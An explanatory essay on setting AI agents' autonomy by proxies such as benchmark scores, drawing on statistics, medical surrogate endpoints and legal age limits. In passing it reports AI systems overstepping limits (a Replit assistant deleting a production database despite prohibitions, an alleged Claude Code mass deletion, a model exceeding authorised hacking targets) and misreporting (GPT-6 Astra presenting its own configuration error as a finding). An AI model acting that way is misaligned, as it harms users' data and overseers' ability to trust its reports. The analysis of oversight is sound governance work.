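# Using measurable proxies such as model size or benchmark scores to set graduated autonomy for AI systems

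## What it means to set autonomy by a proxy

Anyone who deploys an AI system has to decide how much it may do before a person checks. That decision depends on whether the system is competent to act alone, which no test measures directly. Developers, regulators and users therefore rely on things they can measure, such as the computation used to train a model, its score on a standard test, or the hours it has run without a serious fault. A quantity that people use in place of competence when they make a decision is a *proxy*. A proxy rule gives a system more or less freedom to act as that quantity changes.

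Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, an AI model with tools for reading files, writing code and running commands. An engineer approves each change before it reaches the live systems that customers depend on. The company then adopts a rule that any version of the agent that solves at least 90% of the tasks in a standard programming test may change live systems without approval.

The rule has four parts. The measure is the share of test tasks solved. The cut-off, the value at which the decision changes, is 90%. The authority granted is permission to change live systems without an engineer's approval. The monitoring is whatever the company does afterwards to find out whether it made a mistake and limit the damage, such as logging every command or withdrawing the permission after an incident.

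Any one of these can be wrong while the others are sound. The company might choose a good test but set the cut-off too low, or choose a sensible cut-off but grant a permission far wider than anything in the test, such as the power to delete customer records. Monitoring can also be too slow. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, deleted files at that rate, more than 450 a second. An engineer who reads the logs each morning would find out too late to stop an agent working at that speed.

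The rule can also fail in two ways. The company makes a false grant if it gives authority to a system that lacks the competence for it, such as a version that scores 92% and then wrecks the payment system. It makes a false refusal if it keeps the engineer in place when a version that scored 88% would have done the work safely.

The models behind such agents get their abilities from training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading method, so that people can compare models by score.

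The choice of proxy can change which system gets more autonomy. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index and publishes versions for single fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A company that gave more autonomy to systems scoring above 165 would give it only to Astra if it used the overall index, and only to Fable if it used the software one.

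### Capability, conduct and authority

Here, competence means the skill, reliability and judgement that would justify letting a system act alone. Capability is narrower and means what a system can do at its best. Conduct is what the system does in use, including whether it follows its instructions and stays within its limits.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Deleting a database takes little skill, so Replit's customers would have learned next to nothing from a higher programming score about whether the assistant would respect a prohibition.

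OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrate the same point. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 74.1% for the new model and 72.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether each model would go beyond the target it was authorized to attack when given a difficult or impossible hacking task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A cut-off on DeepSWE could barely have separated the two models, though their scores differ more on other coding benchmarks.

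Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement, though the field has not settled on how to use the term. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it a property of the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as the developer's decision about how far the agent should operate without its user. Under this second definition, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each step, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unattended all day. The second definition is more useful for proxy rules because a company can change how often an agent stops to consult someone far more easily than it can change what the agent is able to do.

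Authority is the autonomy that someone permits a system to exercise, and it may be less than the system is capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the oil company ExxonMobil, points out that human organisations routinely separate authority from capability. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. Similarly, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that could prepare a valid order to a stockbroker but is not permitted to place it.

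Deployment scope covers who may use a system, for which tasks, in which places and with which tools. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, explains why scope needs its own decision. A robot that can run a warehouse unattended does not automatically have permission to work at the same level of autonomy in a care home. Its capability is the same in both buildings, but the people around it and the available oversight differ. For the coding agent, scope might range from one internal tool that only staff use to every system the company runs.

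### Why competence is hard to measure

A benchmark needs tasks with gradable answers, which much real work lacks. Epoch AI tried models on jobs its own staff do and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models met 65% of those standards on average, and did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in a later round none of six models met the employee standard, although two of them top Epoch's own capability index. These results come from one organisation applying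 its own standard. Grading real work this way is about as close to measuring competence directly as anyone gets, but it takes far more effort than running a benchmark.

Another difficulty with judgement is that competent people disagree about it. Suppose the coding agent finds a fault at two in the morning and can either repair it at once or wake an engineer. A grader can check whether the repair works, but whether the agent should have acted alone depends on how the company weighs a longer outage against a bad fix. A bank and a games studio may reasonably weigh these differently.

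Reliability is easier to define, but an average score hides it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) has an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. Both can have a pass rate of 60%. The second model would reach it by passing, for example, six tasks three times each and three tasks twice each, for 24 successes in 40 attempts. An engineer could give the first model its six tasks and keep the other four, but could not safely give the second model any of the ten.

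Rabanser and colleagues looked for this kind of gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service, and tested the models with reworded instructions and faults injected into the tools. Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, but their combined measure of reliability, which covers consistency, robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, rose only slightly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Newer models did break fewer rules and state their confidence more accurately, and the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Still, the result is a problem for the coding company, because its test score could climb for two years while the agent's behaviour became barely more consistent from one run to the next.

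The failures that matter most are rare. If an agent does something disastrous with probability *p* on each task, the chance that *K* trials all pass without disaster is (1 − *p*)^*K*. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*K*, so *K* clean trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only disaster rates above about 3/*K*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the same bound to successes, where 128 failed attempts at a problem are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. A thousand clean trials of the coding agent would be consistent with a disaster rate as high as about 0.3%, or about four disasters a week at 200 changes a day. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean trials that all resemble the live work.

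### One score, two opposite uses

A high capability score is evidence that a system can do a task, which is a reason to give it more authority. It is also evidence that the system could do more harm, either by misbehaving or by being misused, which is a reason for more safeguards.

Programming shows the problem clearly, because finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model to date on a variety of coding tasks. By the logic of the 90% rule, it should have had more autonomy than any other model. Instead, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records, the company decided against general release and gave the model to selected organisations for defensive security work, because it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.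 Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. The ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. In one test it took full control of ten fully patched programs, a result that the two earlier models in the comparison never reached.

If the coding agent's score rises from 86% to 94%, the company's rule no longer requires the engineer's approval. But the company's security team may have its own rule that a person must approve every command on live systems from any agent scoring above 90%, because an agent that good could find a way around the access controls. The same increase in score would then have opposite effects under the two rules.

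The conflict eases if the company adds a safeguard other than the approval it wants to drop. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-6 Astra. When it announced the model, it said users could delegate to it with greater confidence, and also reported that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The model works at length on ordinary tasks but refuses advanced hacking ones, and automatic monitors stop actions that look unauthorised. OpenAI concedes that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. The arrangement also depends on telling dangerous tasks from ordinary ones, which is hard when both consist of reading code and looking for mistakes.

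The two uses also require reading the evidence differently. A company that uses a score as grounds for trust should worry that it is too high, for instance because the model saw the answers in training, while a company that uses it as a warning should worry that it is too low. Trust should therefore be based on what the agent does reliably under ordinary conditions, and warnings on the most that anyone could get it to do. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has a success rate of 88.0% with one try at each task and 99.2% with up to four. An employer who will run the agent once should look at the lower figure, but someone defending against attacks should look at the higher one, because an attacker can keep trying.

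### Deciding and triggering

Under the company's rule, a score of 90% is enough to end the approval step, with no further checks. The company could instead have used the same measure and cut-off to trigger a review, in which engineers would read the agent's logs, try it on a service where mistakes do little harm, and test whether it obeys prohibitions.

Feng and colleagues sketch a procedure in which test results decide an agent's autonomy rating. An evaluator first runs the agent without help from a user, and if it reaches a set threshold on all the main tasks, it receives the highest of five ratings. Otherwise, a user helps a little more each round until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the rating. This procedure fits poorly with their own definition of autonomy, which depends on how much user involvement the developer built in, because it measures the least involvement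 the agent needs. An agent designed to ask for input often might still receive the highest rating if it could manage without asking. Under their more cautious proposal for certificates, an outside body would test the agent and examine a documented argument that it stays at or below a stated level.

A rule can also fall between deciding and triggering, by using a score to withhold authority but not to grant it. In the rule Zheng and colleagues built, a capability assessment sets the highest level of autonomy open to a system. Reviewers then choose a level at or below that ceiling based on the possible impact, who answers for mistakes, and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. They count a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository as reversible, because the repository keeps earlier versions, and an agent's control commands to a chemical process as irreversible. The company's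 agent could take both kinds of action in one afternoon, since a change to a web page is easy to undo and a deleted table of customer records may not be. A single score cannot capture that difference, which is a good reason not to grant permission based on the score alone.

Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use, and warn against treating a pass as sufficient. They also suggest raising these minimums for agents with more autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks (the figure in the company's rule) and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its output but unacceptable when it works on its own.

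How good a proxy must be depends on which of these roles it has. A proxy used to make the decision must track competence closely on both sides of the cut-off, because every error leads to a false grant or a false refusal. A minimum driving age can be much cruder, since it only excludes people, and the rest must still pass a driving test. A proxy that triggers a review can also be cruder, provided that it errs towards too many reviews. A needless review takes some engineers a few days, whereas a dangerous system below the cut-off gets no review at all, which is a reason to set triggers low. Somebody must also carry out the review and be free to refuse, because if the reviewers approve every agent that reaches 90%, the outcome still depends only on the score.

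## How closely a proxy must track competence

The software company's rule requires its coding agent to solve 90% of the test tasks, with no stated reason for choosing 90% over 80% or 99%. To choose the cut-off deliberately, the company has to know how closely scores track competence and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A short calculation connects the two and shows that a score can be quite informative about competence yet almost useless as the only basis for a decision.

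### Deriving the cut-off

The score and competence are each measured here in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, from their average across all the systems considered. The two are assumed to follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation *r*. At *r* = 0 the score carries no information about competence, and at *r* = 1 it determines competence exactly.

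Systems with the same score, *x*, have an average competence of *rx*. This is closer to the overall average than *x* is, because an unusually high score partly reflects luck or skills that matter only in the test. The competence of individual systems still varies around *rx*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

If the job requires competence of at least *c*, a typical system with this score clears the requirement by *rx* − *c*. The probability that a system falls short is exactly *a* when that margin equals *z*√(1 − *r*²). Here *z* is the normal quantile for 1 − *a*, the number of standard deviations above average that marks off the top share *a* of a bell curve. For *a* = 1% it is about 2.33. Solving for *x* gives:

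cut-off = (*c* + *z*√(1 − *r*²)) / *r*

Suppose the job needs only average competence, so *c* = 0 and half of all systems qualify. Suppose also that the company accepts a 1% risk from a system that scores exactly at the cut-off.

| Correlation *r* | Cut-off, in standard deviations above average | Share of all systems that pass | Share of competent systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 13% | 74% |
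| 0.7 | 2.37 | 0.9% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 4.03 | 0.003% | over 99.99% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call excellent, the rule rejects about three out of four competent systems. The company could avoid most of those false refusals by setting the cut-off at the average score. But then about 14% of the systems that pass would be incompetent at *r* = 0.9, and a third at *r* = 0.5.

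The requirement *c* matters as much as the correlation. For a job that only the top 16% of systems can do (*c* = 1), the cut-off at *r* = 0.9 rises to 2.24 and about 1.3% pass. For a job that 98% of systems can do (*c* = −2), a correlation of 0.5 puts the cut-off almost exactly at the average score, and about half pass. A weak proxy can therefore be good enough for easy work, where only a few systems need to be screened out.

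Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives a cut-off of the same form for deciding whether a company can release a change to an AI product because its test score went up, without first trying the change on users. In one worked example, a customer-support agent, changes in the test score explain 60% of the variation in how changes affect users. With a 10% limit on the risk that a released change does no good or does harm, the score has to rise by at least 2.94 percentage points. In this example, 14% of changes meet that cut-off, 6% score badly enough to reject outright, and the remaining 80% still need an experiment on users. Halving the random error in the test lowers the cut-off to 2.36 points, so running more test tasks can help, but it reduces only the part of the mismatch between test scores and effects on users that comes from chance.

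The risk limit applies to systems that score exactly at the cut-off, and systems that score higher are less likely to be incompetent. In the table's first row, only about 0.2% of all passing systems are incompetent. A company loses this safety margin if its engineers keep adjusting the agent and stop as soon as it passes, because the versions they submit will then cluster just above the cut-off, where the risk is close to the full 1%.

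### What the normal model leaves out

The formula depends most on the part of the distribution with the least data. At *r* = 0.5, the cut-off is about four standard deviations out, and about one system in 36,000 would pass. Nobody has checked that many distinct models against real work, so nobody knows whether the straight-line relation between score and competence holds that far out. A cut-off this extreme is best read as a sign that the proxy cannot justify granting the autonomy.

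The bell shape may matter less than one would expect. Schultzberg simulated a release rule that should keep the share of bad releases below 10%, then broke its assumptions one at a time. The share was 6.0% when extreme effects were more common than in a normal distribution, and 4.2% when the test-score effects were lopsided. But it reached 26% when one change in five came from a hidden group whose scores had a weaker and shifted relation to the outcome, even though the estimate of the overall correlation was nearly right. For the coding agent, the hidden group might be versions whose training data included the test's own tasks. If the company knew which versions those were, it could set a separate cut-off for them.

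Competence also varies by task. An agent may be ready to edit web pages but far from ready to restructure a database, so the company needs a separate *c* and *r* for each authority it might grant. The model treats *r* as fixed, but a measure tends to track its target less well once people try to improve their score on it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

### The costs of false grants and false refusals

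The 1% in the worked example was arbitrary. A better figure comes from the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct grant, which is also what the company gives up by a false refusal, and let *L* be the loss from a false grant. If a system falls short with probability *p*, granting it authority brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. That is positive when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

and the right-hand side is the value of *a* to use in the cut-off formula. Choosing 1% amounts to judging a false grant 99 times as costly as a false refusal.

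Suppose a correct grant saves the company $1,000 a month in engineers' time. If the agent can change only web pages, and every earlier version is saved, a false grant might cost $4,000 to notice and repair. The company should accept up to a 20% chance that the agent is not competent. If the agent can also delete customer records that have no backup, the loss might be $10 million, and the tolerable risk falls to about 0.01%. At *r* = 0.7, the cut-off rises from 0.86 standard deviations to 3.79, and the share of systems that pass drops from 20% to 0.007%.

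Reversibility lowers *L*, because when someone can undo an action, the loss is only the harm done before anyone notices plus the cost of repair. If the company keeps tested backups that reduce the $10 million loss to $19,000 of downtime and restoration, the tolerable risk rises to 5%, and at *r* = 0.7 nearly 5% of systems pass. Without backups, the company would need a test with a correlation above 0.9 to pass the same share. Backups are probably easier to get, but they can't undo a password leak or recover a fraudulent payment that has left the bank. Undoing an action also works only if someone notices in time.

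The calculation changes again if the company can pay for a review before deciding. Suppose a review costs *k* and always reveals whether the system is competent. Granting authority without one saves *k* but carries an expected loss of *pL*, so it makes sense only when *p* < *k*/*L*. With a $190 review and the $19,000 loss, that limit is 1%, compared with 5% when the company could only grant or refuse. At *r* = 0.7, the company would grant authority to about 0.9% of systems and refuse 19% based on the score alone, and would review the remaining four in five or so. Real reviews make mistakes, which weakens the case for them, but a company with a cheap and reasonably accurate review would still decide few cases on a mediocre proxy alone.

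There are two reasons for more caution. First, the company may not bear the whole loss. If $9 million of the $10 million falls on customers, a company that counts only its own losses will accept ten times too much risk, which is one argument for letting a regulator or an insurer set *a*. Second, the loss can grow with the score, since a more capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong. A higher score then both lowers *p* and raises *L*, and if *L* rises fast enough, no score justifies granting the autonomy.

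### Restriction of range

A correlation describes a particular group, and it usually shrinks when the group's members are more alike. University admissions are the standard example. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) explains that a university that selects by entrance exam later sees grades only for the applicants it admitted. Exam scores vary little among those students, so other influences account for more of the variation in their grades, and the exam looks like a poor predictor.

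The same thing happens when a company looks only at frontier models, the most capable ones available. Suppose scores and competence have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. Scores then account for 0.81 of the variance in competence, and other factors account for the remaining 0.19. If the standard deviation of scores among frontier models is only 0.3 times as large, the scores' contribution falls to 0.81 × 0.3², or about 0.073, while that of the other factors stays at 0.19. The correlation among frontier models is then the square root of 0.073/(0.073 + 0.19), or about 0.53. This calculation reverses a standard correction formula developed by the psychologist Robert Thorndike.

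A company that missed this might read that *r* = 0.9, look up the cut-off of 1.13, and set it at 1.13 standard deviations above the frontier average for a job that needs average frontier competence. A system at that cut-off would have a 24% chance of falling short, not 1%. The correct cut-off is 3.76 frontier standard deviations above that average, which practically no frontier model would reach.

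The opposite mistake is to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks those who passed, which the psychologist Cyril Burt, quoted in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, called a "time-honoured fallacy". A benchmark that cannot separate the five best models may still be good at keeping weak ones away from live systems. A rule that screens every model on the market should therefore be judged by the correlation across all of them, rather than the correlation among frontier models, which is relevant when choosing between those.

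Thorndike's formula assumes that score and competence are related by a straight line with even scatter around it. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the formula fails. In each of two groups, effects on the score are unrelated to effects on the outcome, but one group has higher averages on both. The correlation is 0.9 when the groups are pooled. Thorndike's formula would predict about 0.55 within each group, but the true figure is zero. Models of different generations may resemble such groups, since newer ones tend to be better at almost everything. A high correlation across generations is therefore weak evidence that the score tracks differences in competence between two versions of the same agent.

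### Substitute outcomes in medicine

A trial that waits for patients to die or relapse can take many years, so medical researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. This measure, called a surrogate endpoint, is a proxy for the outcome patients care about, and regulators have approved drugs based on surrogate endpoints.

The best-known failure concerns irregular heartbeats. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that ventricular arrhythmia, a disturbance in the heart's lower chambers, is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed it effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans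 a year eventually took them, although no trial had shown that they saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six premature ventricular beats an hour, with few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to find one that suppressed the arrhythmia. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that they succeeded for 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits (75%), who were then randomly assigned to receive either the active drug or a placebo. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* notes that neither patients nor doctors knew which.

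After an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of arrhythmia or suffered a cardiac arrest, against 9 of the 725 on placebo. Counting deaths from all causes, 56 patients on the drugs and 22 on placebo had died, so the drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A later trial of moricizine also ended early because of excess deaths.

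Every patient in CAST's main phase had already passed the proxy test, because the opening phase kept only people whose heartbeats had responded to treatment. Similarly, if a company admits only high-scoring agents to live work, that requirement cannot reveal a harm that high scorers share. CAST could detect such a harm because it had a placebo group and counted deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

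#### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice set a stricter standard for surrogates in the year of CAST's first results. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate as a measure for which a test of "no difference between the treatments" is also a valid test of no difference in the true outcome. In practice, this requires prediction and capture. Prediction means that the surrogate carries information about the true outcome. Capture means that among patients with the same surrogate history, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they received. Prentice adds that the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out in the average risk.

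The heart drugs met the prediction condition, because arrhythmia is associated with a higher risk of death, but they failed the capture condition. If they had affected survival only by suppressing arrhythmia, deaths should have fallen, so they must also have acted by some other route. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended routes the most important reason that surrogates fail, and conclude that correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a measure a surrogate for it.

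How well a surrogate captures a treatment's effect depends on the treatment, so no measure is a good surrogate for every treatment. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol itself has a mixed record as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but raised deaths from other causes by 24%, so total mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

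#### Tests across many trials

Prentice's capture condition proved hard to verify, and statisticians turned to checking more directly whether, across many past trials, treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows that a surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes but be a poor guide to a treatment's effect on those outcomes. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those whose tumour disappeared after drug treatment before surgery had relapses or other adverse events at less than half the rate of the other patients. Yet a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events. For another type of breast cancer treatment, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

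Buyse and colleagues offer several explanations for such gaps, one of which applies to autonomy rules. Doctors who see a poor result on the surrogate may switch the patient to a more aggressive treatment, which evens out the final results. Likewise, if the software company watches its low-scoring agents more closely, those agents may cause no more incidents than the high-scoring ones. Judged by the incident log, the score would then look worthless even if it tracked competence well.

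*End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* describes the scale that Germany's health technology institute uses for these correlations between effects. A correlation of 0.85 or more is strong evidence for a surrogate, and 0.7 or less is weak evidence. With a 1% risk and *c* = 0, the cut-off formula lets about 7% of cases through at a correlation of 0.85. Regulators often accept weaker evidence. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* examined 73 approved uses of cancer drugs without a documented survival benefit. For 35 of them, the researchers found no published study of whether the surrogate tracked survival, and for 21 of the other 38, the published correlation was 0.7 or less.

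### Which criteria an AI company could check

In the AI case, the treatment is a change to the model, the surrogate is the test score, and the outcome is what happens in live use. The prediction condition is the easiest to check, because the company can compare each past version's test score with how often engineers had to reject or undo that version's changes.

The capture condition is harder to check. Schultzberg points out that an ordinary test scores a model's outputs on prepared tasks, while the outcome is measured on users, so no single unit has both measurements. Scoring the same live sessions that supply the outcome would fix this, but errors in the two measurements may then be related, which makes the proxy look better than it is. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the true explained share was 60%, but related errors made it appear to be 98%.

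A rougher check is whether two versions with nearly equal scores but different training behave alike. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have similar DeepSWE scores but very different records on unauthorised targets, so DeepSWE fails the capture condition as a measure of whether an agent keeps to its limits.

The comparison across many trials transfers best, because it needs only a list of past changes with the effect of each on the score and on users. Schultzberg proves that it can succeed where Prentice's capture condition fails, and can fail where that condition holds, so a company still has to check both. Raw data can also understate or overstate the relationship. In the support-agent example, random error in the two measurements makes a true explained share of 60% look like 24%. Subtracting the known error corrects this if the list is complete. If the company tried only changes that had already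 passed an informal check, the same correction can produce a perfect correlation where none exists.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Differences in the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The formula set the cut-off at a gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so every headline would still have needed a live experiment. The rule therefore prevented decisions based on a proxy that did not work. Clarity is an odd proxy for clicks, and a rating designed to predict clicks might have done better.

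The method needs a long record. In simulations with a 5% limit on bad releases, a record of 100 past changes produced a rule that broke the limit 20% of the time, and a record of 400 did so 6% of the time. A company that updates its coding agent every day could collect 400 comparable changes within a year or two if it measured something common, such as changes that engineers had to undo. Rarer failures, such as a wrecked customer database, would not appear often enough in any such record. A developer that releases five entire models a year would need twenty years to reach 100, and by then the oldest would have little in common with the newest.

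## Age limits in law as a model, and where the comparison fails

Minimum ages have served as proxies in law for far longer than any benchmark has in AI. Legislators want voters who understand their choice and drivers who don't take stupid risks. Officials can't measure those qualities in everyone, so they use age instead. The cut-off is a birthday, and the authority granted is a vote, a driving licence or the right to marry. Monitoring afterwards varies a great deal. A court can ban a dangerous driver, but nobody checks whether an 18-year-old voted sensibly.

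An age limit is easy to apply, because an official only has to read a birth certificate. It is also hard to manipulate. People can lie about their age, but they can't reach 18 sooner by practicing. *Legal Age* (Boni-Saenz, 2022) describes the case of Emile Ratelband, a Dutchman who asked a court in 2018 to change his legal age from 69 to 49 because he felt younger and was in excellent physical shape. The court refused, even though he offered to give up his pension until he qualified for it again.

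An age limit is simple, but it is wrong about many individuals on both sides of the line. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 people aged 11 to 18, measured their self-control, risky decisions and emotional processing, and estimated each person's age from the results. The estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with real age, so the two shared only about half of their variation, even though the researchers had built the estimate to match age. Physical maturity is also linked to cognitive ability, separately from age. In *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence*, adolescents with more mature bones had better working memory and processed information faster than others of the same age, while older adolescents had better verbal abilities regardless of bone maturity. *Chronological age and biological maturity are separately positively associated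 with inhibitory control* found that age and physical maturity were each associated with better self-control among 736 people aged 9 to 15.

Legislators can live with that many errors in voting, because one careless vote does almost no harm.

### When a crude rule beats individual judgement

Instead of setting an age limit, the law can have an official decide case by case whether someone is mature enough. Lawyers call the age limit a rule and the instruction to judge maturity a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the effort each requires in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more work to draw up, because lawmakers have to settle its content in advance. A standard takes more work each time someone applies it, because the official has to work out what it requires, as does anyone trying to predict the decision. Rules therefore suit decisions that come up often in much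 the same form, and standards suit rare or very varied ones.

Suppose a rule costs *D* more to draw up than a standard, saves *s* each time someone applies it, and loses *e* more each time through cruder decisions. Over *N* decisions, the rule is the better choice when

*N*(*s* − *e*) > *D*

Say the software company spends $20,000 working out which of its coding agent's changes need an engineer's approval. If the resulting rule saves $10 of an engineer's time per change but adds $2 in mistakes, it pays for itself after 2,500 changes, which takes less than two weeks at 200 changes a day. If it adds $12 in mistakes instead, the company loses $2 on every change and never recovers the $20,000.

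The cost of individual review is one reason to doubt the comparison between voters and AI models. An electoral office has to make a decision about every resident, and interviewing ten million people at $50 each would cost $500 million. A developer releases a handful of models a year, each of which may do millions of jobs, so even a million-dollar review adds very little to the cost of each job. Cost is a good reason to have rules about an agent's individual actions, which nobody could review one by one, but a poor reason to trust a whole model because of one score.

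Rules also reduce the need to trust the judgement of whoever applies them. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats a rule as a generalisation that people keep following even in cases where it misfires. A restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance will turn away some quiet dogs and admit some loud customers. A manager told to keep out anything disruptive could, in theory, get every case right, but managers misjudge animals and have favourites, so the owner may reasonably prefer the ban's errors to the manager's. A crude rule can therefore work better than individual judgement even when everyone knows the rule is often wrong.

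An age limit gives officials much less room for abuse than a test of fitness does. American voting law is the standard example. Before the civil rights legislation of 1964 and 1965, officials in southern states used tests of supposed fitness to vote to keep Black citizens off the electoral roll. The people who review an AI model before launch may also have a stake in the result, especially if they work for the company selling it, and a fixed cut-off limits how far that stake can influence their decision. It does so only if someone else picks the test, because a company that can choose its benchmark after seeing the results has as much discretion as it had before.

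### The voting age as a dispute about proxies

Philosophers who disagree about the voting age mostly disagree about what age is standing in for, and whether anything could do the job better.

In *What Should the Voting Age Be?*, Nelkin starts from the presumption that every citizen may vote, so anyone who wants to exclude 16- and 17-year-olds must justify it. Many people who favour a lower voting age argue that 16-year-olds reason about as well as adults. Nelkin accepts this but thinks voters also need the capacity to act on their own judgement despite impulses and pressure. She takes this distinction between reasoning and acting on one's judgement from criminal law. Under the English M'Naghten rule, insanity excuses defendants who did not know what they were doing or did not know it was wrong. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, also excuses people who knew that an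 act was wrong but whose illness left them without substantial capacity to obey the law.

A lower voting age is harder to defend if voters must also have self-control, because self-control keeps developing well after 16 and peer pressure is most influential between 14 and 18. Nelkin replies that capacity depends on the setting. Voters mark their ballots in private, where they can defy their friends without consequence, and they usually have time to think. In those conditions, 16-year-olds are probably as capable as adults, even if they are not in the situations where many crimes happen. She therefore settles on 16, but would change the number if the psychological findings changed.

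Her evidence about the setting is indirect, because it relies on research suggesting that 16-year-olds decide as maturely as adults when they can deliberate, when emotional and social influences are weak, and when someone can give them objective information about the options. A patient with a doctor has all of these conditions. A voter in a heated campaign may have only the privacy of the voting booth, although this is also true of adult voters.

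Nelkin would rather use age than test the capacities themselves, because people would disagree about how to build the test and its mistakes would probably fall hardest on those with the worst schooling. She accepts some false grants, since plenty of adults lack the capacities too. The competent 15-year-old is a harder case, because the age limit does seem to wrong that person. But that wrong ends within a year, whereas someone who does badly on written tests may fail them for life.

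The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe raises a more general objection about criminal liability. If age is only a stand-in for capacity, we ought to replace it as soon as something else predicts capacity better. But we would recoil from using height, or age combined with race, even if it were the better predictor, so Yaffe concludes that the age limit must have some other basis. Nelkin answers that people are less attached to particular ages than Yaffe supposes, given that societies once held seven-year-olds criminally liable. More importantly, Nelkin argues that we want more from a proxy than accuracy. A limit based on race would make race look like what matters, and that false impression could do enough harm to rule out the proxy however well it predicted capacity. Nelkin's answer seems right, and it means that correlation alone can never justify a proxy.

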